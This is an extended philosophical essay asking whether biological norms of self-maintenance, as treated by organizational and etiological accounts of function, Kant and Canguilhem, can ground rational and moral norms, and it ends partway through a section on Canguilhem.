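# Whether biological norms of self-maintenance can ground rational and moral norms

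## What a successful derivation would have to show

A norm is a standard by which something can succeed or fail, or be correct or incorrect, right or wrong. Rules of grammar, laws, recipes and the principles of logic are all norms, and people made most of them. Living things seem to be subject to some norms that nobody made. For example, a heart can fail, and a seedling can do badly. Several philosophers trace such norms to self-maintenance, the activity by which a system helps preserve the conditions it needs to exist. In *Biological Organization*, Leonardo Bich contrasts organisms with artifacts on this point. An organism has to keep replacing its proteins because they degrade quickly, whereas most artifacts can sit idle for a very long time, and a damaged one stays damaged. The question is whether anyone can derive the norms of reasoning and morality from these biological norms.

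### One case, four norms

A man has eaten nothing for a week. A child beside him, who is just as hungry, is holding a loaf of bread with mould on the crust. Most people would accept that the man's stomach ought to digest the food that reaches it, that he ought to eat, that he ought to believe what the evidence shows about the bread, including that it is mouldy, and that he ought not to steal it from the child.

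The claim about his stomach states a functional norm, a standard for how a part or process of a system ought to work. A stomach that secretes no acid is failing in a way that a stone at the bottom of a pond is not, though nobody blames the stomach or offers it reasons.

The hungry man ought to eat. This is a prudential norm, a standard for action that comes from the agent's own good. It applies to the man as a whole and to something he can choose to do. It is also different from his hunger. A large meal after a long fast can kill, so it is prudent for him to eat small portions even when he is hungry enough to want the whole loaf.

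Rational norms apply to belief, to inference, and to the fit between a person's ends and the means he takes to them. Suppose a person's bread is mouldy, which is evidence that it may make him ill. Believing the bread is safe would comfort him, and the comfort might even do him some good, but it would not make the bread any safer. So a belief can help a person even if he rationally ought not to hold it.

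A moral norm is a standard for how to treat others, and perhaps oneself, that does not stop applying just because following it would leave the agent worse off. The child is just as hungry as the man, so the man cannot appeal to a need that the child lacks.

A person can meet one of these norms while violating another. The man might steal the loaf, believe truly that it is mouldy, and digest it perfectly. Proving that his stomach ought to digest the loaf would therefore prove nothing about theft, although the shared word "ought" makes it easy to think otherwise. Biological norms also differ among themselves. Veit (2023), in *Two Kinds of Biological Normativity*, distinguishes the "objective" normativity of functions and pathologies, which English-language philosophers of biology discuss, from a "subjective" normativity that belongs to the living subject, a theme of the continental tradition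 of Georges Canguilhem and Kurt Goldstein. He argues that the relation between the two has had too little attention. A derivation that starts with the functions of organs and ends with norms for the whole person would have to explain that relation.

### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume complained that writers on morals tend to begin with statements about God or human affairs that use "is" and "is not", then switch without notice to statements that all use "ought". Hume observed that "ought" expresses a new relation, and said the writer must explain how it can follow from relations that are entirely different. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives the usual modern version, which is that nobody can deduce a conclusion containing moral words from premises that contain none.

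The starving man's case shows a gap between biological facts and norms even before any moral question arises. He will die unless he eats, and the loaf is food, but it does not follow that he ought to eat. Leaving the child aside, the conclusion follows if we add the premise that he ought to do whatever keeps him alive, but the biology has not supplied the "ought" in that premise.

In an example of Hume's, an oak drops an acorn, and the sapling grows until it overtops and destroys its parent. The relations are the same as in parricide, since the parent caused the offspring's existence and the offspring then caused the parent's death, but nobody finds the sapling guilty. Hume aimed the example at philosophers who thought that reason detects morality in the relations between things. It is an equally good objection to a biological ethics that moves too quickly from self-maintenance to morality.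 Both trees maintain themselves, and the sapling does well by the standards of saplings, but nothing here is morally right or wrong. Hume also denied that the word "natural" distinguishes virtue from vice. Both are natural in the sense of not being miraculous, and if "natural" means "usual", heroic virtue may be the least natural thing there is.

Readers disagree about how much Hume's passage rules out. Some take it to rule out every inference from "is" to "ought", while others think it raises a difficulty that a good enough argument could meet. Hume explained vice by a feeling of disapproval that people have from the constitution of their nature, so he did not object to tracing moral distinctions to facts about human beings. This leaves room for an argument from biological norms. If it is simply a fact about stomachs that they ought to digest, then the facts already include an "ought", and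 the defender of biological norms does not have to derive one from premises that lack it. The defender still has to show that the "ought" of digestion and the "ought" of morality are the same kind of thing, or that there is an intelligible route from the first to the second.

### Imperatives with and without conditions

The standard vocabulary for how these "oughts" differ comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. Kant wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its representation of laws, that is, on principles it grasps. An imperative states such a principle for a will that does not follow it automatically. The word "ought" would have no use for a perfectly good will, because such a will would already be in harmony with the law.

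A hypothetical imperative binds an agent only if the agent has a certain end. Some hypothetical imperatives are rules of skill, which can be good instructions whatever the worth of the end. A physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing him are equally good in this sense. Others are counsels of prudence, which concern the means to happiness. Kant thought we could safely assume that every human being seeks happiness, but that prudence can only advise, because people cannot be certain what would make them happy. Someone who wishes for a long life, for example, may be miserable throughout it. This example is awkward for any theory that starts from survival, because it shows that staying alive and living well are different ends.

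Why hypothetical imperatives bind is no great mystery. Whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason governs him. But the same explanation shows the way out: we can always "be rid of the precept if we give up the aim". A hunger striker who is ready to die has given up the aim that eating serves. (One requirement survives even then, which is to take the means or drop the end. It holds whatever the end may be, so prudence already relies on a norm of reason that the wish to live did not provide.)

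A categorical imperative binds every rational agent, whatever ends the agent has. Kant argued that because no condition limits it, it can require only that the agent's maxim, the principle on which he acts, be fit to serve as a law for everyone. His formula is therefore to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law. The man beside the child would still be bound by this demand if he lost interest in honesty.

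Kant also warned that some imperatives look categorical but are not. "Do not make a lying promise" may only be advice to protect one's own credit in case the lie is discovered. A derivation from survival is especially likely to produce norms of this kind. If the man should leave the bread alone because thieves provoke retaliation, the norm forbids the same act that morality forbids, but it stops applying once he is sure that nobody is watching. Kant held that no empirical fact about human nature could yield a moral law.

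### Kant's natural purpose

Kant also wrote the account of organisms from which the biological program descends. In the *Critique of Judgement*, he calls a thing a natural purpose if it is both cause and effect of itself. A tree meets this definition in three ways: it produces other trees of its kind, it grows by converting foreign matter into its own substance, and its parts sustain one another. The tree produces its leaves and depends on them, since stripping them repeatedly kills it. Like the parts of a tree, the parts of a watch exist for the sake of the whole. But one wheel only moves another and does not produce it, and a broken watch does not repair itself.

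Natural purposes come with norms. On this view, we judge that an eye ought to be fit for seeing, but no such standard applies to a stone that someone happens to build with. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a paper on the present-day heirs of this idea, uses an example from the philosopher Philippe Huneman. The laws of physics explain equally well a normal chick and a malformed one that cannot live, so someone who knew only those laws would find nothing special about the normal chick.

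Kant held that the concept of a natural purpose is regulative rather than constitutive, meaning that it guides inquiry but does not settle what the object is. He therefore did not conclude that organisms really have purposes. He thought anatomists could not give up the maxim that nothing in an animal is in vain, just as physicists could not give up the maxim that nothing happens by chance. But *Critique of Judgment §§75-77* explains that we do not observe purposes in nature and instead add the concept in thought to guide our own judgment. Kant thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who would explain a blade of grass without appeal to intention, but he also declined to rule out that mere mechanism produces it.

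Kreines, in *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck*, observes that Kant seems to answer both yes and no to the question of whether teleology, explanation by purposes, legitimately applies to living things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* reports several attempts to resolve this tension. Hannah Ginsborg argues that an organism can be subject to normative standards without anyone having designed it to meet them. Andrea Gambarotto thinks the notion of a natural purpose is unstable because Kant never separated purpose from intention. Ginsborg's proposal is more useful for a derivation because it doesn't require a designer, but it leaves open whether the standard is in the organism or in our way of regarding it.

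The organizational account holds that functional norms come from a living system's present self-maintaining organization. Its advocates accept Kant's description of the tree without his caution, and take these norms to be real. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* defends this position. Its central claim is that purpose and mechanism belong to one causal network, which organisms realize through closure of constraints (an arrangement in which the parts that channel a system's processes depend on one another for their continued existence). Supporters of the rival etiological account, on which functional norms come from what past natural selection favored, also take the norms to be real.

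It matters a good deal whether either group is right. If Kant's caution was justified, "the stomach ought to digest" describes how biologists have to think about stomachs. It would then be a derived norm, one that applies to a thing only because a designer, user or observer set it, and every later step would depend on a standard supplied by the observer. A butterfly that is half male and half female illustrates the problem. It might be a defective specimen, a sound specimen of some other type, or a reason to revise our idea of the type. As long as the standard lies in the observer's idea, examining the butterfly more closely will not settle which of these it is.

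### Three meanings of "ground"

The claim that life grounds norms can be about origin, constitution or justification. As a claim about origin, it means that life is the historical source of a norm or is necessary for anyone to have it. As a claim about constitution, it means that the norm consists in some fact about living things. For example, one might hold that for a stomach to be subject to a standard just is for it to have a certain role in keeping the body alive. As a claim about justification, it means that facts about life give an agent good reason to comply with the norm.

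Origin is the easiest of these to establish. Human reasoners could not have existed without living bodies, and natural selection very likely helped shape human sympathy and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* calls such explanations "descriptive evolutionary ethics" to distinguish them from other appeals to evolution in moral philosophy.

Showing where a norm comes from does not justify it. Being alive enables a man to steal bread as much as to leave it alone, and a condition that both acts share cannot favor one of them. Similarly, natural selection may explain why adults feel tenderness toward children, but it may also explain why they distrust strangers. If such a history were enough to justify a norm, it would justify both. A brain also needs oxygen to add, yet nobody cites oxygen in a proof that seven and five make twelve.

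In *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard treats the demand for justification as a question about the right of moral concepts "to give laws to us". In an example quoted in *Normativity and Motivation* (2017), she imagines a theory on which right actions are those that promote the preservation of the species, and supposes its defenders can prove that evolution has given human beings a strong instinct to act accordingly. To an onlooker, this would explain a great deal of moral conduct. But someone morally required to make a terrible sacrifice could accept the whole explanation and still not see why she should make it. Origins do sometimes matter to justification. If someone learns that she would have held a belief whether or not it was true, she has less reason to trust it. But such a discovery weakens the support for a belief, so it doesn't show how facts about origins could provide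 the justification that the derivation needs.

Claims about constitution are harder to classify. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, but someone who doesn't want to play has no reason to make one. Likewise, a theory might define exactly what it is for a stomach to fail without explaining why its owner should care. The comparison with chess could fail, though, for activities an agent cannot leave. People cannot pause being alive, and perhaps anyone who forms beliefs is already answerable to the truth. A derivation probably has the best chance of succeeding if it starts from norms that apply to an agent because of the kind of thing it is. It would still have to show that being unable to leave a practice gives someone a reason to do well in it.

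### Five tests and four steps

A derivation that reached the moral norm in the starving man's case would have to pass five tests.

1. Error is possible. If whatever a stomach does counts as what it ought to do, there is no norm, only a description of stomachs. The account must allow that a stomach which has stopped digesting still ought to digest.
2. The norm is the system's own. A watch can run slow, but only by the standard of people who want to know the time. The stomach's standard, and later the man's, must hold without a designer, user or observer to set it.
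3. The agent can act on it. A stomach conforms to its norm or fails to, and that is all it can do. The man can notice that the bread belongs to the child and hold back for that reason. The account needs to explain this difference, which is close to Kant's difference between working according to a law and acting on the representation of one.
4. Its authority does not depend on a wish to live. A man who no longer cares whether he survives still ought not to rob the child, and he still has no business believing that mouldy bread is fresh.
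5. Its content matches what reason or morality demands. "Believe whatever keeps you alive" might be a perfectly natural norm, and might even bind everyone, but it is not the norm of believing what the evidence shows. Similarly, "take the bread if you can do so safely" is not a moral norm about theft.

Some philosophers will think the fourth and fifth tests unfair because morality may never have had the unconditional authority that Kant ascribed to it. Hume, for example, based morality on sentiment and gave it no such authority. This is a respectable view, but a philosopher who takes it is offering a biological replacement for the moral norm instead of deriving it, and must then argue that people should accept the replacement.

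The derivation has four steps. The first is to derive a standard for the stomach from self-maintenance, and the tests of error and ownership already apply here. The second is to derive self-set norms, which requires showing that the living being as a whole sets standards for its own activity and has something at stake in meeting them. The third step, to truth and reasoning, is harder because a person can survive through a false belief or die because of a true one. The last step is to moral obligation, where the derivation has to give the man a reason to leave the bread where it is when the life it would save is the child's.

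## Step one: from self-maintenance to how a part ought to work

A living cell holds together only while it keeps rebuilding itself, so cutting it at an arbitrary point usually leaves no cell, whereas splitting a rock leaves two smaller rocks. The derivation starts from this difference. Christensen and Bickhard's *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* (2002) calls a system like the cell autonomous. Such a system interacts with its surroundings as a single whole and does work that creates some of the conditions for its own existence.

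Christensen and Bickhard hold that a process serves a function when it helps keep an autonomous system in existence. In their simplest example, the system consists of three processes, A, B and C, and each can run only while the other two stay within certain ranges. The organization survives while every process stays within its range and breaks down otherwise. Christensen and Bickhard identify the norms of the system with these limits. They define "autonomous" by two physical conditions, doing work and holding together, so the account doesn't rely on a term of praise, which would make it circular. Either condition can occur without the other, as when a rock holds together without doing any work to do so.

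The heartbeat moves blood, which brings nutrients to an animal's cells and takes away their waste. Without this transport the cells stop working, including those of the heart. So when a heart stops, the basic dysfunction is that the cells no longer get the transport they need. On this account, heart failure is worse than short-sightedness because every process in the body depends on the metabolism of its cells, whereas an animal with poor eyesight may get by if it listens harder for predators. Walking also helps push blood through the legs, which is why people who sit still on long flights can develop clots. The calf muscles therefore have a function in circulation even if natural selection never favored them for it.

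Christensen and Bickhard are more cautious about what it is to *have* a function. A stopped heart is not serving one. To say that it still has the function of pumping blood, and is failing at it, we need something that connects this heart with pumping. Christensen and Bickhard leave open what that connection is, although they expect evolutionary history to be part of the answer. A derivation of norms from self-maintenance needs the connection, because without it the stopped heart would not be failing.

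Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, try to do without the history. They hold that a trait has a function if and only if it meets these conditions:

1. The trait helps maintain the organization of the system it belongs to.
2. That organization helps produce and maintain the trait.
3. The system is differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

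The first two conditions form a loop. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, in the sense that an animal whose heart did not pump would die, and its heart would die too. Mossio and colleagues think the loop also yields a norm. They argue that the system has to behave in a particular way because "otherwise it would cease to exist", and conclude that the conditions of its existence are the norms of its activity.

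### Constraints and closure

An organism keeps replacing its matter, so the loop cannot consist of particular molecules holding one another in place. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, describe the loop in terms of what steers the flow of matter.

A process is any change in the system, such as a chemical reaction that turns A into B. A constraint acts on a process but stays the same for as long as the process takes. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction from A to B because it speeds up the reaction and comes out intact. Over a longer period the enzyme decays, so a thing is a constraint only relative to a time scale. Whether it is a constraint also depends on which process we are studying. Rider (2024) points out in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* that a red blood cell is a constraint on the chemistry inside it, but for someone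 studying the circulation it is part of what flows.

Constraint C2 depends on constraint C1 if C1 acts on a process that produces C2. For example, a cell makes the enzyme with the help of ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and messenger RNA, which carries the instructions. Assembling the enzyme uses up neither of them, so both are constraints on its production, and the enzyme depends on both. A set of constraints has closure if every member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. Closure applies only to the dependence among constraints, so energy and matter still pass through the organism.

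### A heart, a candle flame and the water cycle

The heart easily meets these conditions. It helps maintain the animal by circulating blood, the animal's body grew it and keeps it supplied, and the animal has other organs that contribute in different ways. The heart is also a constraint in the technical sense, because it directs the flow of blood and a single heartbeat does not wear it out.

A candle flame meets the first two requirements, because its combustion helps maintain the conditions for combustion. Its heat keeps the temperature above the point at which wax vapor burns, vaporizes more wax, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries off waste gases. But the flame lacks differentiation. All of its chemistry converges on a single pattern, and it builds no separate structures with separate jobs. (The wick is a separate structure, but the flame did not make it.) Mossio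 and colleagues conclude that the components of a flame have no functions. However, they require differentiation only for functions, and think that the self-maintaining loop alone is enough for a norm. It seems to follow that a flame weakening in a draft is falling short of a norm.

The philosopher Michael Ruse used the water cycle as a counterexample to the idea that circular causation is enough for function. The sea evaporates, the vapor falls as rain, and rivers return the water to the sea. Mossio and colleagues reply in a note that the cycle may maintain itself but isn't differentiated. This isn't very convincing, because clouds, rivers and seas are different structures that do different things. Mossio and Bich (2017) give a better reply in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, where they argue that a circular system determines itself only if it produces constraints that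 act on it. The sun and the shape of the land steer the water, and the cycle produces neither. A river does carve its own bed, but the cycle would continue even if it didn't.

The second requirement also separates functional things from merely useful ones. Food and oxygen help maintain an animal, but the animal does not produce them. By this test, the starving man's stomach has a function, but the loaf of bread is only useful to him.

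The third requirement is a sensible place to start dividing the system's labor among its parts, but it is less clear why an "ought" for parts should first appear exactly there. Mossio and colleagues imagine a catalyst that does nothing except help make copies of itself. There are no functions in this system because there is only one kind of contribution. If some of the molecules start producing a different kind, which forms a membrane and keeps the raw materials concentrated, then the catalysts and the membrane both have functions.

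### Functions from history or from organization

The etiological account, which bases a part's function on past natural selection, has been the dominant view among philosophers. It implies the same functions as the organizational account for most organs, but the conclusions, or the reasons for them, differ in the following cases.

| Case | Etiological account | Organizational account |
|---|---|---|
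| A new trait that benefits the first animal to have it | No function yet, because selection has not had time to favor it | A function as soon as it helps maintain the animal that maintains it |
| A heart too malformed to pump | It malfunctions, because selection favored ancestral hearts for pumping | It malfunctions, because animals of this kind maintain themselves with a pumping heart |
| A reproductive organ | A function, because such organs enabled ancestors to reproduce | No function in the individual's own maintenance, but perhaps one in the maintenance of a larger system |

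The case of the new trait favors the organizational account. Ruth Millikan, a leading defender of the etiological view, accepts that if an exact molecular double of an organism formed by accident, its parts would have no functions. Christensen and Bickhard object that functions would then make no causal difference, since two physically identical bodies could differ in whether their parts had functions. They add that selection can favor a new trait only if it is already useful, and that "useful" is itself a normative word. An etiological theorist can answer that a trait can be useful for something that is not its function. Noses, for example, are useful for holding up eyeglasses, but few people would call that their function. Mossio and colleagues are willing to call it a secondary function, which shows how broadly they apply the term.

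The malformed heart is a bigger problem for the organizational account than the table suggests. It does not help maintain the animal, so it fails the first requirement and therefore has no function. But a trait with no function cannot malfunction. To avoid this, Mossio and colleagues assign functions to types of trait within a class of systems, such as human beings, whose members have certain ways of maintaining themselves. Humans can reorganize their lives without sight but not without circulation, so a human heart ought to pump even if it is too malformed to do so.

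This works only if something determines which class a body belongs to. Suppose a machine keeps alive a baby whose heart has never pumped. The baby's own organization has never included a working heart, so the standard for its heart has to come from other human beings. Mossio and colleagues allow that what counts as a basic way of staying alive depends on the context in which one defines the class. If biologists choose that context, the heart's standard comes partly from them and not entirely from the system itself. An etiological theorist has less difficulty here, because nobody chooses the baby's ancestry.

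Reproductive organs raise the question of whose norms apply to them. Mossio and colleagues concede that these organs do not help maintain the individual that has them. They suggest that a lineage or an ecosystem might be a second-order self-maintaining system, which produces individuals and depends on them, but they admit that nobody has yet worked out the theory. Christensen and Bickhard already count species as autonomous systems, held together by reproduction. On either view, the norm for an ovary comes from something larger than the animal. A Pacific salmon dies soon after it spawns, so spawning is bad by the standard of the fish's own continued existence but good by the standard of its lineage. Anyone who wants to build on "the organism's norms" has to say which standard they mean.

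### Corti and the rain

The philosopher Luca Corti argued in 2023 that the organizational account fails at an earlier point. Its defenders say that a part must do its work because otherwise the system would cease to exist, and they infer that the part ought to do it. Corti asks what licenses the inference, and offers a parallel:

1. Rain can exist only if the sun warms the sea enough.
2. So if the sun did not warm the sea, there would be no rain.
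3. So the sun ought to warm the sea.

The first two lines are true, but the third is absurd. The sun even qualifies as a constraint on the water cycle, because it drives evaporation and evaporation does not alter it. But the first two lines contain only a causal condition, and nothing in them supports the "ought" in the third.

The natural reply is that the sun is outside the water cycle, whereas an organism's parts produce one another. Corti therefore restates the argument to include closure. Constraint C1 makes possible the process that produces C2, and C2 makes possible a process that eventually produces C1. If C1 stops doing its work, C2 will not come into existence, and before long neither will C1. All of this may be true of an enzyme, but it only replaces one causal condition with two that depend on each other. Adding "so C1 ought to do its work" is the same leap as before. Corti grants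 that closure makes organisms a special case for explanation, since few other things have this causal structure. But it does not make them a special case for norms, because showing that a condition lies inside a system does not show that the system has a norm of its own.

Two dead trees in a forest might lean against each other so that both would fall if either slipped. Their dependence is mutual and entirely internal to the pair, but this does not mean that either tree ought to stay where it is. A defender of closure will reply, correctly, that the trees do not produce each other, but still has to explain why mutual production should bring in an "ought" when mutual support does not.

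Corti looks for a meaning of "exist" that would repair the argument. If it means coming into existence or remaining in existence, the conditions are causal. It might instead mean being conceivable, on the ground that nothing counts as a biological constraint outside a closed organization, much as nobody counts as a wife without a spouse. But that is a rule for using the word "constraint", and it doesn't imply that a heart ought to pump. Appealing to the whole organism instead of its parts doesn't help, because the conditions for its persistence are just as causal. These conditions do explain why hearts are there, but a causal explanation need not have normative consequences. Corti thinks this last point counts equally against the etiological account. Selection is a causal process too, so replacing closure with selection history leads to the same difficulty.

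Corti suggests two reasons why the original argument sounds so plausible. First, we tend to think the existence of living things is good, and we read this into the premises. Second, saying that a system must "do" something "in order to" exist makes it sound like an agent with an aim, although the account defines all of these terms causally.

The objection defeats any attempt to deduce the norm from the causal facts. It has less force against an identity claim, which Christensen and Bickhard can be read as making, since they say that norms *are* limits within which an organization survives. Heat is molecular motion, even though nobody could have deduced heat from the concept of molecular motion. But physicists justified that identity by showing how moving molecules do what heat does, such as making gases expand. Justifying the identity for norms would require showing that limits on survival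 do what norms do, which includes making some outcomes failures and not just endings. A flame also has such limits, but it is not obvious that a flame fails when it goes out.

### Garson's panic disorder

Before Corti, Garson (2017) objected in *Against Organizational Functions* that organizational accounts are too liberal because they assign functions to things that have none. Rider recounts two of Garson's cases. In the first, a gas leak in a laboratory knocks out every scientist who comes to seal it, so the leak persists because of what it does. The second is panic disorder, in which each attack leaves a person more nervous and changes the adrenal system in ways that make another attack more likely. Because the attacks help preserve the condition that produces them, panic appears to have a function on these accounts, even though panic disorder is a clear case of dysfunction. Garson examines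 three ways organizational theorists have tried to avoid the objection and argues that all of them fail.

Rider replies that these are cycles, not cases of closure. Balls on a frictionless billiard table could go on colliding forever, but they would never make or repair a ball. Likewise, the gas leak does not produce the pipe. Panic disorder does involve living parts that depend on one another, but only the larger system they belong to, the person, has closure. The person's body regulates its own alarm responses, and an alarm that goes off without danger fails by the standard of that regulation, even if it keeps itself going.

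This excludes the gas leak, but panic is harder to exclude. Because blind people survive, Mossio and colleagues can count eyes as functional only by allowing that a trait contributes to a system's organization if that *specific* organization would not exist without it, even if the system could reorganize and survive. If someone avoids trains and crowds and has arranged a whole life around panic attacks, that specific way of living would not exist without the panic. A defender may say that it is a worse way of staying alive than the ordinary one, but the account was meant to explain terms like "worse". The defender could measure "worse" by the chances of survival, but many anxious people live to a great age.

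Corti thinks this case shows the same mistake as the rain example. If no set of causal conditions implies an "ought", we can always find something that meets the conditions but to which the "ought" plainly doesn't apply. Tightening the definition rules out such counterexamples one at a time but doesn't fix the inference.

### Supplying the missing "ought"

Direct replies to Corti are hard to find. Rider, writing a year later, answers Garson and does not cite Corti's argument. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* maintains that the organizational approach succeeds in naturalizing purpose because it keeps Kant's idea that the parts of an organism produce one another, without relying on his further idea that an idea of the whole has to guide them. This makes it easier to see how a natural process could have a purpose, but it also makes Corti's objection more pressing. For Kant, the idea of the whole set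 the standard by which one chick was normal and another malformed. Without it, the standard has to come from the mutual production of parts, which is the causal relation that Corti says cannot supply one.

Biologists could stipulate the norm instead of deriving it. They could decide to say that a part "ought" to do whatever closure requires of it, and justify the decision by how much it helps them explain. Corti mentions this option, and Bauer (2015) had already proposed something close to it. Bauer assigns norms directly to physical systems kept stable by counteracting constraints, without starting from a theory of function. He argues that this accounts for how norms help explain things in biology and cognitive science.

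Rider thinks we should judge closure as a model, by its usefulness, and not as a definition that a single odd case could refute, and gives some evidence that it is useful in research. For example, the theorist Maël Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto used it to model how breast cells form tissue in a three-dimensional culture. The model treats nutrients, mechanical forces and the cells themselves as layers of constraint, and researchers can add or remove constraints to find out what each contributes. This is a good reason to believe in closure but a weaker reason to believe in the "ought", because a researcher could remove a constraint and record the result without calling anything a norm.

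Stipulation also has a limit that better evidence would not remove. In 2006 astronomers stipulated a meaning for the word "planet". Whether Pluto met that definition was then an objective matter, but not meeting it did not make Pluto defective. Similarly, we could determine objectively which hearts fall short of a stipulated functional norm, but the claim that falling short is a failure would still rest on our choice of words.

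Another way out is to add the premise that continuing to exist is good for an animal. An animal needs its heart to pump in order to continue existing, so pumping is good for the animal, and a heart that does not pump is failing it. Rain is then no longer a problem, because nothing is good or bad for rain. According to Corti, some theorists, including Peter McLaughlin, are ready to accept this kind of premise about value. But the premise does not follow from closure as its defenders define it, and adding it puts at risk the claim to have explained norms in natural terms. It is also doubtful that continuing to exist is good for an animal in incurable pain.

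In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) agrees that something is missing from organizational theories. He argues that they never identify a beneficiary, an individual for whose sake the work goes on. He also points out that self-organizing processes tend to destroy the conditions they depend on, as a flame burns up its wax. His alternative, teleodynamics, links several such processes so that each restrains the others' tendency to run down, and he thinks an individual with ends of its own emerges from this arrangement. The arrangement does distinguish organisms from flames. But processes that restrain one another are related causally, just like constraints that produce one another, so Corti could ask again where the "ought" comes in.

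In the most recent proposal, *Relational Normativity*, Li (2026) argues that "X ought to do Y" always has three elements: the thing we are judging, a standard, and the perspective of a whole system. Li treats the etiological and organizational accounts as compatible, because the first describes where functions came from and the second describes how present organisms realize them. On Li's view, normative judgments gain substantive force only when the system's self-maintenance is fragile, meaning that a component could physically fail, that the failure might be irreversible, and that it would threaten the system's existence.

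Fragility does seem necessary for this sort of norm, since a norm requires that error be possible, but the claim that fragility generates the norm faces a familiar objection. A large ice sheet stays frozen partly because it is so thick that its surface lies high up in cold air. If it thins too much, the surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, and the ice may never grow back. Failure is possible, may be irreversible and threatens the whole ice sheet, yet its summit has no obligation to stay high. Li can fairly reply that an ice sheet lacks the organization of a living thing, but then organization explains the norm, and the proposal was meant to explain what organization alone could not. The possibility of failure, its irreversibility and the threat to existence are three further causal facts. Saying that something is "at stake" adds to them only if the organism has something to lose,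 and whether it does is the question the proposal was supposed to answer.

A strict reading of the third condition would also leave out many ordinary functions. Mild short-sightedness seldom threatens anyone's existence, but we still think the eye is not working as it should.

### If Corti is right

Most of the biology is unaffected. Cells still depend on the circulation and the circulation on the heart, and a failing heart still does more damage than a failing eye. Closure still distinguishes an animal from the water cycle. Many conditionals also remain true, such as that the heart must pump if the animal is to live. These are true even if nobody designed the animal, uses it or cares about it. They are probably enough for a cardiologist, since patients generally want to live.

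The conditionals also allow for a modest kind of error. A heart can do well or badly relative to the animal's survival, at least once we know what to compare it with. But we now have to state survival as a condition, and the conditional gives no reason to prefer survival to anything else. In this respect it is like Kant's rules of skill, which are equally useful to a physician and a poisoner.

So the unconditional claim that the man's stomach ought to digest fails. Someone who wants to continue the derivation can treat functional norms as a convenient way of talking about what keeps organisms alive, and look elsewhere for normative authority. Or they can try to show that survival is already an end for the organism itself, so that the "ought" depends on the organism's own end rather than one chosen by the biologist. That end would have to belong to the whole organism, because a stomach has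 no ends.

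## Step two: from working parts to norms a living being sets for itself

A stomach has no ends of its own, but the person it belongs to may have some, even before thinking about them. Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher who also qualified as a physician, defended a view of this kind in his 1943 medical thesis. In *The Normal and the Pathological* (2000), the book that grew out of the thesis, he called life "a normative activity". For him, to be normative in the fullest sense is to establish norms, not just to do well or badly by some standard, and judging things by existing norms is secondary.

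Canguilhem's main evidence is that living things are not indifferent to their circumstances. A ball rolling across a smooth floor has no preferred direction, but even the simplest organism takes in some substances and expels others. If its waste stays inside and poisons it, every step of the poisoning obeys the laws of chemistry, but the organism's own activity was directed at expelling the waste. He identifies the norm with that activity.

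### The average and the healthy

"Normal" can mean average or as things should be, and doctors easily confuse the two. New Humanist repeats Canguilhem's story of a physiologist who collected urine from a railway station urinal used by people of all nations, and believed he could analyze "average European urine". He may well have obtained an average, but a doctor wouldn't treat a patient just for differing from it.

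In an essay with the same title as the book, *The Normal and the Pathological* (2018), Canguilhem argues that neither an organism nor its environment is normal on its own. A mutant animal differs from the rest of its species, but if conditions change, its descendants may replace the others. If "unusual" meant "diseased", we would have to say that disease had produced health by reproduction. So an anomaly is just a difference that becomes an illness only in relation to a particular way of living. Domestic animals, for example, survive with anomalies that would soon kill them in the wild.

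Canguilhem concludes that health is the capacity to live by more than one norm and to establish a new one when conditions change. A sick organism also has norms, but they are narrower and let it cope only in what the neurologist Kurt Goldstein called a "shrunken" environment.

Canguilhem's argument about diabetes shows what this adds to ordinary measurement. The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard used the disease to argue that illness differs from health only in degree. Healthy blood always contains sugar, which the body itself produces, and when the concentration passes a threshold the kidneys let sugar into the urine. On Bernard's view, a diabetic simply has more sugar in the blood than a healthy person. Canguilhem accepts the measurements but denies that they define the disease. A concentration indicates illness only when a clinician relates it to the patient's life, and diabetes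 changes how the whole body handles food, not just one quantity in the blood. Suppose two people have the same blood sugar this morning, but one has taken a fixed dose of insulin and cannot safely skip lunch or run for a train. The other can do both without thinking about it. The person on insulin lives under a narrower norm, even though the readings are the same.

In the case of panic disorder, this lets Canguilhem say that a life arranged around the attacks is worse than an ordinary one because it works only where there are no trains or crowds. Chances of survival could not explain why it is worse.

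Health in this sense is different from survival. A patient may survive for decades in a sterile room without being healthy, while a healthy animal explores and fights, and can die as a result. Canguilhem calls health the luxury of being able to fall ill and recover. He says that living, even for animals, is more than self-preservation, because it involves facing risks and overcoming them.

He expects the objection that "narrower" and "inferior" are subjective terms. He replies that the subjectivity is universal, citing as evidence that human beings have practiced medicine everywhere and at all times. This is good evidence that people mind being ill, but little evidence about bacteria. For simpler organisms he relies on a different argument, that we could not explain the normativity of human consciousness unless it already existed "in embryo" in life. On this view, doctors can seek to restore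 health only because living things were already struggling against what harms them. The argument is weak as it stands, because human beings also have grammar, and nobody expects to find grammar in embryo in bacteria. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only show where human norms came from.

In Veit's terms, the norm for a heart is objective and Canguilhem's norm is subjective. An organism can meet one without meeting the other. A man who has lost a leg lacks a working part, but he may adapt to new conditions better than most people. A patient whose organs all do what survival requires may have a life confined to one room. So even a correct account of working parts would not be enough to judge how the whole organism is doing.

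### A new norm is not a new law

After a week without food, a man's body has switched to burning mostly fat, and his brain gets a growing share of its energy from ketones, which his liver makes from fat. In Canguilhem's sense, his body has established a new norm. But it did so without any judgment about whether the change was justified, and nobody could sensibly demand such a judgment from it.

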